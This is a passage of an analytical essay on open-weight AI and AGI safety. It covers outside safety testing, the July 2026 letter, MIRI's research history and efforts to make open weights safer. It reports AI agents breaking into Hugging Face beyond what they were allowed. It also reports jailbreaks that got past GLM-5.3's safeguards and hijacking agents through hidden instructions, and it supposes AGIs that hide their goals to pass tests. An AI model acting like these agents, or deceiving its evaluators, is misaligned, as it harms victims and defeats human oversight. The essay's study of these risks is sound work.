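Hibbard also drew on his experience with Vis5D, a 3D data visualization program he released as open source in 1989. None of the problems he had feared occurred, and the generosity of other users surprised him. He calls this evidence anecdotal. It is also limited because Vis5D offered very little to anyone who wanted to do harm.

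### Safety research by outsiders

Researchers can learn things by changing a model's weights that they would miss by only prompting it. In O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 experiments, for example, a safeguard called circuit breaking held up against prompts but not against fine-tuning. A researcher without access to the weights could easily have concluded that the safeguard was strong.

The team trained its own models, so it did not need a company to release one. But those models were about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and few outside groups could afford to repeat the whole experiment at Kimi K3's scale.

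When the weights are public, outsiders can also test a model without its developer's permission. Z.AI had published no agent-security results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI tried to hijack AI agents running on the model, which usually means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. None of the publicly available attacks worked. GLM-5.2 also appeared to withstand more rounds of new attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than the American closed models that CAISI tested. In the same assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

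Z.AI's competitors can check its claims too. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said it had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including systems to screen risky requests and training to reject malicious tasks. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic benefits commercially from this comparison, but anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on that model.

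None of these findings strictly required public weights. Outsiders can fine-tune a model and attack its safeguards through a service the developer runs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators get the most accurate results when they can examine a model's internal workings. This access also makes it easier for them to reverse engineer the model, but a developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers or having the evaluators work on site. Özcan and colleagues suggest letting credentialed researchers download models that are too dangerous to publish.

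The main weakness of vetted access is that the developer decides who gets it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, to assess how its models had behaved, and said they would publish their findings and the terms of their work. This outside check is useful, but OpenAI chose who did it. A Chinese company might not give vetted access to an American government agency such as CAISI, but CAISI did not have to ask for it with GLM-5.2.

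Hrant Kostanyan makes this complaint more harshly in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). He writes that closed laboratories design their own tests, mark their own work and ask the public to trust the results. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an AI company that publicly supports open weights. His complaint is a good reason for a law giving outsiders access, so that developers cannot pick only friendly evaluators, but a weaker reason to give everyone a copy of the model.

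The research argument is also much stronger for ordinary models than for an AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement but leave out the condition. If lessons from weaker models apply to AGI, researchers can learn them before anyone publishes an AGI. Otherwise, they will have to study the AGI itself, and vetted access would be a safer way to allow that than publishing it.

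### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

During the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the attacking agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The Indian Express thought the model was probably Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Hugging Face has not named it.

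The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. With AI's help they did in hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

In its own account, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the log. Others have overstated the model's role. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the company used it to detect the attack, and Kostanyan writes that the company used it to deter the attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

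Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that attackers ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open source is the fastest way to give those capabilities to everyone. His business depends on open models, but in this case closed models caused the damage because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test, and an open model helped the victim understand what had happened.

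Vetted access might also have worked. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' hacking capabilities. If OpenAI had done this before July, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2. But Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to an outside provider during an attack, and OpenAI's own models were carrying out the attack.

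### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had similarly capable models. They say that head start ended with GLM-5.3, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

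Z.AI tried a shorter version of the same approach. It gave selected security partners GLM-5.3 first and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Both counts come from the companies, and they include flaws that may not have been fixed. Two weeks is not much time, because a defender can usually find a flaw much faster than every affected user can install the repair.

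Open weights also give attackers privacy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who use a closed model risk revealing their methods and targets to its provider. He thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 let them run a capable agent in private. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

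Defenders have a great advantage in software because they can copy a fix to any number of machines with almost no effort. Defence is harder in biology. In his July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei worried that a capable AI might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines.

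Giving attackers and defenders the same AI may not help them equally. Suppose a new vaccine takes one month to design and eleven months to test, manufacture and give to people. AI that makes design ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 months to 11.1. If nearly all of an attacker's work is design, the same AI could cut their preparation time almost tenfold.

People can prepare some defences against a pandemic in advance, such as stockpiles of masks and better ventilation, and an attacker still needs laboratory skills that an AI may not be able to provide. Amodei doesn't measure the risk he is worried about, but his argument shows why Hugging Face's success in analysing a computer attack is weak evidence about defending against a pandemic, which is closer to an existential risk.

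Hibbard accepted that open source AI might let malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs, but he hoped that the "good guy" AIs would stop them. He expected AI to progress gradually to human level, with perhaps years or even decades more before an explosive increase in intelligence. He thought democratic governments could use that time and their much greater resources to win the race with an open source design.

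If takeoff is that slow, wide access to good AI might help a great deal. A takeoff lasting days would leave defenders little time to use it. However fast takeoff is, if everyone defends themselves with copies of the same AGI and that AGI has hidden bad goals, the defenders' copies will have them too.

### Concentration of power

AGI could cause an existential catastrophe even if it always obeyed its owners, because they might use it to rule everyone else permanently. Dictators have so far needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, but an AGI could do those jobs. It could also help a regime survive its leader's death, which has often been a chance for change.

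Hibbard uses this danger to answer people who want to keep AI secret, as governments do with weapons designs. He agrees that secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons has arguably helped humanity, but thinks this is because the elites who hold the secrets have little to gain from using the weapons. Using them destroys wealth and undermines the user's legitimacy. He argues that selfish use of AI would instead make an elite richer and more powerful, and that the elite could use AI to prevent anyone else from building it.

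*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Goertzel adds a technical argument that an AGI would be much less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people with different interests contributed to it and governed it. He says stories of AI catastrophe usually assume that a single actor builds the AGI.

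Wide participation could stop a few people from choosing selfish goals for everyone, but it would do less to prevent an AGI from having goals that nobody chose. Even if a million people supplied an AGI's training data and voted on its aims, the training could still produce a system that only appeared to share those aims. Open weights would also weaken the shared governance that Goertzel wants, because anyone who lost a vote could copy the AGI and change the copy's goals.

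### Open weights without the computers

People with the same AGI would not have equal power if some of them had far more computers. Suppose a company has a million AI chips and a university has a hundred. The company can run 10,000 times as many copies, so it can do far more research, business or surveillance. Nobody can take the university's AGI away, but the university cannot hold the company in check by itself.

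*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a November 2026 post by danielms, defends open weights by citing the importance of computing power. The writer, who works for a company that runs open models for customers, agrees with Scott Alexander that few developers could use open weights to reach the frontier. If that is right, open weights also do less to stop the biggest companies from pulling further ahead.

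Krikorian (2026) reports in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the money spent on it. The figures come from Mozilla, which supports open weights and where Krikorian is chief technology officer. Some of that difference benefits users, who pay less, but the companies that collect the other 96% have far more money to spend on chips.

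Kostanyan, writing for the World Economic Forum, cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of language models through online services. The figure probably overstates their share of all use, since it leaves out businesses that run open models on their own machines.

Krikorian argues that power is moving from models to the software around them, which controls what a model can see, remember and do. With different software, one developer can use an open model to build a telephone scam and another can use the same model to build a nurses' advice line. He says the large laboratories are quietly closing off this surrounding software. A country or company could therefore have a free copy of the model and still depend on one of those laboratories.

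Open weights protect people from losing access. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the models were offline for nearly three weeks. No government could have cut off everyone who had already downloaded the open-weight model GLM-5.2. This is reassuring to people who fear a government with total control over AI, but it alarms those who worry that nobody could switch off an AGI.

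Spreading computing power would probably do more than spreading model weights to reduce the risk of permanent rule by a few people. Governments could also limit what the owners of the largest data centres may do, although a government might itself be seeking such rule.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The fullest recent exchange about these benefits began on 24 July 2026, when technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3 the week before, and American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Krikorian counted 35 companies on the letter at first, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270. Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July.

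| | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | Developers lose control of weights once they release them, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse | Open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good that widens access, helps competition in some uses and gives customers more control |
| Safeguards | A broad community can find faults and develop protections | Open weights are at least as likely to make this harder |
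| Defence | Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use | Broad access may help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Concentration of power | A few closed models create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers | The main danger is an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights |
| Policy | No premature restrictions, and more computing power for start-ups and researchers | Mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, and action against chip sales to China and industrial-scale distillation |

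The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. He also thinks it would be pointless to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the users he worries about. Both sides want targeted legal and commercial rules for distillation, although the letter's signatories also defend it as a normal way to improve models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found the letter's position on distillation its one surprising part.

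Both sides also have money at stake. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that open models could increase the use of AI around the world and so raise sales of Nvidia's chips. Microsoft sells cloud computing that customers can use to run open models, and Hugging Face, another signatory, hosts them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Axios reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

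A ban on Chinese open models would have protected Anthropic from competition, so Amodei's opposition to one makes him more credible. But the restrictions he does support, on chips and distillation, would also hold back some of his cheapest competitors. OpenAI and Google, which also make most of their AI money from closed models, both signed the letter, but it did not commit them to publishing anything.

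Neither document gives much evidence for its claims about defence. The signatories compare AI with open-source software but don't address the fact that model weights can't be read the way code can. Amodei says testing should decide whether open models pose a greater risk. But by November, Cybernews was quoting Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, as saying that open models carry "more risk by definition", a claim that doesn't depend on testing.

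The letter is mainly about business and national competitiveness, and does not discuss existential risk. Amodei includes "serious alignment problems" among his concerns, but his detailed example is misuse. For an open AGI, the most important disagreement is about when governments should act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when people can recover from the first accident and withdraw the product. They might not be able to do either with an AGI that could end humanity's future, so the case for testing first is much stronger there. However, an AGI that hid its goals might still pass the tests.

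## What safety organisations choose to work on

Safety organisations spend far less than the companies that build AI, but what they work on can still change the risk. A safety-first design will be ready when AGI becomes possible only if someone has spent years looking for one. Even then, it will protect nobody if developers can't or won't use it. Safety research can also speed up AGI, because its results may help people build more capable systems and it can bring money and talented people to the companies that build them.

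### Theory first or building first

Muehlhauser opened his 2012 dialogue with Goertzel by listing points on which he thought they agreed: that AGI was likely this century, that it could be a disaster or the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and that a good result would take careful effort. They disagreed about what that effort should be.

Goertzel wrote in his 2010 essay that someone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should not build AGI or publish theories of how to build it, but should look for a design they can prove in advance to be good. He said this was why the Singularity Institute's researchers were not working on any practical AGI.

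Goertzel doubted that theory alone was the best way to make progress. He proposed that researchers first build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study these systems' ethics and intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as creating a superhuman AI, pausing AGI development, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and dangerous technologies. He thought most AI researchers already agreed, at least implicitly, with something like this plan.

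The plan works only if people can safely experiment on early AGIs and the lessons still apply to much stronger ones. People who expect a hard takeoff fear that an early AGI might improve itself beyond control during the experiments, while those who expect a treacherous turn fear that it would behave well in all of them.

Goertzel also wanted researchers to work openly, which would make the collective decision hard to enforce. If humanity chose to pause, anyone with the published code could carry on. He admitted that nasty people might take early AGIs and hastily create a superhuman one. He also doubted that humanity would ever voluntarily halt technological progress, which gives little reason to expect a pause.

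### Karnofsky's critique

Unlike Goertzel, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had no AGI project to defend. In 2012, his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute. Karnofsky considered existential risk a promising cause for donors, but he thought the institute's work on Friendliness would most likely have no effect, and that if it did have one, it would increase the risk.

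Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AGI and written a seemingly airtight argument that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if the institute then switched the AGI on. The programmers might have expressed their values wrongly, or expressed them correctly without seeing that those values would lead to catastrophe. The AGI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that appeared only after it had changed its surroundings. Karnofsky thought that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and he quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still publish mistaken proofs of security after decades of practice.

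Karnofsky preferred AI that recommends actions, which he called a tool, to AI that carries out its own choices, which he called an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the user the best one but does not drive the car. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best, so a programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can leave the action out. A tool AGI could then help researchers design a safe agent and test its goals before anyone launched it. Karnofsky thought this help might make all earlier theories of Friendliness unnecessary.

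This supports Goertzel's case for experiments but not his project, OpenCog. He was designing it to act on its own goals, which in Karnofsky's terms made it an agent, the more dangerous kind of AI.

Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Reckless developers are a problem for every safety-first design, however good, because someone like Scott Alexander's hypothetical Dr. Amoral would ignore it.

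Karnofsky also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He had made a similar point in an earlier exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), comparing the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. Jaan Tallinn, who supported the work, put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared his position to that of someone with a terminal disease, for whom it makes sense to look for a cure even if the time is not ideal.

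Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who also took part in that conversation, doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for that comparison, and said the actions people thought would defuse the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off.

### Why a tool might not stay a tool

Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and accepted that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Yudkowsky (2012) answered the part about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*.

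Yudkowsky argued that a tool AGI would need most of the same safety research as an agent, because both would need a model of the world and somebody would have to work out from the mathematics what each would do. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an expert who improves sales for an orange company could not do the same for a banana company.

Yudkowsky also thought a tool could be dangerous. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence for making a protein that cures cancer, and nobody can check whether the protein would work. Its designers might require it to give plans that people can understand and predictions that come true. He borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that he will soon die whatever he does. The patient kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no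 cost and makes the prediction accurate.

Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool because most software is. Yudkowsky replied that people mainly notice the software they interact with directly. A car adjusts its fuel mixture and a trading program buys shares within microseconds, both without human approval, because getting approval would take too long or add too little. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

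Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that a simple "master" program could turn a tool into an agent. Someone could do this with Bengio's Scientist AI, and developers now make agents from language models in much the same way. A short program passes the model's answers to other software, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step.

Karnofsky was therefore right that very capable AI could start out as a tool, but wrong to expect it to remain one. His prediction that the institute's theory would be irrelevant was more accurate in one respect, since nobody programs an explicit utility function into today's leading models. But the underlying worry about unintended goals is still relevant, and OpenAI had to deal with a small version of it when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

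### MIRI's research agenda and its turn to secrecy

The institute, by then renamed MIRI, kept working on theory but turned to more specific problems. In a 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. MIRI published its first research agenda the following year. A forum post, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, explains that researchers could already do theoretical work that would make it easier to design safe superhuman systems later. The problems included how to make agents that tolerate errors and learn what people value.

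One of MIRI's main subjects was embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but a robot cannot safely treat its surroundings that way, because its own computer is one of the objects in them. Yudkowsky's example was AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. He pointed out that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head because it assumes a boundary between itself and its environment.

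*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes the aim of MIRI's work on these problems as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect the solutions to be instructions for building an AGI. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave an example from mathematics. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been, but by twenty he was not, because later mathematicians had worked out clearer concepts and passed them on. He hoped to give AGI developers equally clear concepts of what it means to aim an AI at a goal.

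He thought developers could reach AGI without such concepts. Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting for genes that spread, with no understanding of intelligence involved, yet humans now use birth control. Training could similarly produce an AGI that pursues something other than what its developers rewarded.

In 2017 MIRI added research that involved much more programming. It wanted an alternative to gradient descent that was as widely useful but easier to understand and direct. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights. Researchers wrote software, mostly in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions. Soares said their methods would not be able to recognise pictures of cats any time soon.

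MIRI kept the technical details private, and its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) confirmed that it would withhold new results by default. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI had earlier tried "paranoidly" to make sure that Logical Induction, its theory for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was not dangerous before publishing it. She noted that the theory contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

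Secrecy made more sense for the new research because a widely useful replacement for gradient descent could help people build powerful AI, and a careless developer might use it without the parts that made it safe. MIRI was thus applying the claim that openness increases risk to its own safety work. But secrecy kept outsiders from finding mistakes, and MIRI's results could help only if AGI developers eventually received them. Soares hoped to pass on what MIRI had learned before anyone built AGI.

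By testing its ideas in software, MIRI partly accepted Goertzel's long-held view that theory and experiment should develop together. But MIRI's programs were very different from his artificial toddlers, and nobody was trying to teach them ethics. Soares still thought that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to make safe, even after great progress in making such systems more reliable.

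### The failure of 2020

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory behind it was flawed. MIRI had also been moving too slowly, given how soon it thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the project, while MIRI's leaders looked for something more promising.

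MIRI continued to publish other theoretical work, including a new mathematical treatment of agents and a method of reasoning for cases where none of an agent's hypotheses is true. One of its researchers also reviewed 11 proposals for making advanced AI safe, most of which used methods much closer to those of the large companies. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

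MIRI's secrecy makes the failure hard to learn from. If it had published the work, outsiders might have been able to tell which of Soares's three explanations was right, and other researchers might have avoided the same mistakes or found a way around them.

The result fits Goertzel's 2010 warning against waiting to settle theoretical questions that are probably unsolvable. It is not strong evidence that he was right, because one small organisation's failure over about three years does not show that a problem has no solution. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

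Even if theory cannot produce a safe design in time, building AGI without one is no safer. Goertzel thought people should build early systems and learn from them because they could not get proofs in advance. MIRI's leaders drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They remained very pessimistic about most alternatives to their own research, so its failure gave them a stronger reason to want AGI delayed.

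### From research to an international halt

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that the AI safety field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI therefore prioritised policy and public communication. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It continued to do research, but as a smaller part of its work.

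In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Inspectors would track advanced AI chips. The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect.

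The treaty would apply to closed and open developers alike, but it would severely affect open research. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with almost six times the computing power the treaty would allow. The treaty would also have to restrict publication, because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve, and publishing those improvements would make them available to everyone, including developers outside the coalition.

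A treaty could not remove weights that people had already downloaded, though monitoring large groups of chips would make it harder to train those models much further. Monitoring would do less to stop a small team whose design needed little computing power. That is why the ban on research matters so much, and why it would probably affect projects such as Goertzel's Hyperon, even if their training runs stayed below the limit.

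MIRI's call for a halt brought it closer to one part of Goertzel's 2010 plan, which included a pause among the choices that humanity might make together. But Goertzel wanted people to choose after studying early AGIs, whereas MIRI wants them to stop before anyone builds a system that could escape control. MIRI's research had mainly aimed to find a safe design before AGI arrives, but MIRI no longer relies on doing so.

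Karnofsky's 2012 argument about reckless developers supports this change. If such developers would ignore a theory of Friendliness, something has to stop them from launching an AGI. But a treaty only provides time, and someone would still have to find the safe design that MIRI's researchers failed to find, or another way to make superintelligence safe.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

Other safety researchers went to work for the developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, written when OpenAI was best known for its language model GPT-3, describes AI safety as a medium-sized, respectable field with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. The researchers reported slow but encouraging progress. Yudkowsky thought the problem was harder than they believed and their solutions would fail.

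A safety team inside a company can work on its newest models before anyone else sees them, and the company can use the results immediately. OpenAI, for example, deliberately trained gpt-oss to be harmful and used the results in deciding whether to release the model. In-house teams therefore avoid one of MIRI's difficulties, which was getting its research to developers who might not want it. But the company also decides what the team may publish and whether to act on its warnings. Most in-house work produces safeguards that are added to models, so it does little to provide the safety-first design that MIRI thought necessary.

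Open Philanthropy supported this approach in March 2017, when it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Karnofsky, who led the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership, and the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, to do more good than the money. The grant was worth $10 million a year, more than MIRI spent in 2020. In 2012 Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute for avoiding feedback from practical work, and OpenAI got plenty of that feedback by building and testing AI.

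One objection is that the grant also helped a company that was racing to build AGI and had already cut into DeepMind's lead. Even if a company spends every dollar of a safety grant on safety, the grant may free other money for capabilities research, and the approval of a foundation concerned about existential risk may help the company recruit.

Whether a grant for safety work lowers the total risk depends on how much safer it makes a lab's AGI and how much it raises that lab's chance of building AGI first. Suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of building the first AGI, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a more careful rival would otherwise build it with a 10% risk. The total risk is 12%. If a grant reduces the risk from an OpenAI AGI to 15% but doubles OpenAI's chance of finishing first to 40%, the total is still 12%, because OpenAI's higher chance of finishing first cancels the benefit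 of the safety work.

These numbers are invented, and the grant almost certainly did not double OpenAI's chances. OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, so the $30 million was a small addition. The grant's effect through Karnofsky's board seat is much harder to judge, because nobody knows what the board would have done without him. The objection is stronger against the field as a whole, since many safety researchers have worked at AI companies and their work has helped make the companies' products good enough to sell.

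### Making open weights safer

Some researchers try to reduce the danger of open weights, accepting that developers will keep publishing them. The 2026 agenda by Casper and colleagues sets out 16 open technical problems in five areas.

| Area of research | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Keep a model from learning dangerous skills |
| Training that resists tampering, and unlearning | Make it harder to add dangerous skills or restore removed ones |
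| Tests that include tampering | Find out what people could turn a model into before its release |
| Release in stages | Let a developer see how people use a model while it can still withdraw it |
| Tracing models and their origins | Follow altered copies and learn what people do with them |

Several of the problems concern training data. A filter has to work in every language the model learns from, and a developer may not discover it has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run. Researchers also don't know whether a model can work out dangerous information from data that looks harmless. Developers often don't disclose how much they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, which makes their results hard to compare.

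Tracing matters because an open model may pass through many hands before it reaches users. One company might fine-tune it, another might combine it with other software, and anyone who handles it could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off. If the final product causes harm, people may struggle to find out who is responsible.

Casper and colleagues think that developers should be open about their research, methods and tests as well as their weights. They give the independent safety studies that followed the release of DeepSeek R1 as an example of what open weights make possible.

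This work is useful if developers are going to publish weights anyway. But better safeguards could increase the risk if they persuaded a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed, especially if the developer overestimated how long the safeguards would last. Staged release has the clearest value for an AGI because it postpones publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse, but an AGI that hid its goals might behave well through every stage.

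### Whether safety organisations oppose open weights

Some supporters of open weights suspect that people worried about existential risk are behind efforts to restrict them. Scott Alexander replied in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that most safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral". He knew of none that had made the issue central to its activism. A few had proposed policies that would effectively rule out open weights, but he said they all treated this as collateral damage. He asked readers to correct him if he had missed one.

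The published positions mostly support him, with some exceptions. The agenda by Casper and colleagues proposes ways to manage the risks of open models and does not call for a ban. Researchers from safety organisations such as the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and LawZero co-wrote it, though this does not commit their employers to a policy. MIRI's draft treaty would prevent anyone from publishing a new frontier model, but only because it would prevent anyone from training one. This is the sort of collateral damage Alexander described.

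In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some models might soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Seger later became one of Casper's co-authors. In September 2023, protesters outside Meta's office in San Francisco objected to its release of model weights, which they called "irreversible proliferation". Their organiser, Holly Elmore, went on to lead PauseAI US, whose main demand, a halt to frontier AI, is much broader.

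Most of these organisations can therefore fairly be called neutral in their campaigning, but that doesn't reliably indicate what they believe. Alexander, for example, says he is neutral but doubts that open-weight AI can last. His neutrality is largely a choice about where to direct political effort.

He argues that supporters of open weights are powerful and sure they are right, so safety advocates who tried to ban open weights now would use up their influence and goodwill and still lose. He thinks safety advocates should instead make an honest prediction, take no action, and let governments respond after the first serious harm. They should still support policies that are good for other reasons, as long as they admit any damage to open weights. He also sees value in open weights, which could let people own their AI instead of depending on a company, and thinks their defenders deserve a chance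 to prove him wrong.

Alexander would devote political effort in advance only to dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligence among these. He excludes criminal hacking because the damage would be visible and governments could react. Bioterrorism worries him more, but he excludes it too, partly because past attacks by non-state groups have typically killed nobody.

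This is a sensible way to use limited influence if closed developers stay ahead and smaller disasters come first. It is much less suitable for an open-weight AGI that could hide its goals. Alexander wants to prevent that danger in advance, and nobody could undo the release. He accepts this risk partly because he expects closed AIs to have about six months to prepare. A safety organisation that doubts those closed AIs will be aligned has a stronger reason to act before the weights are public.
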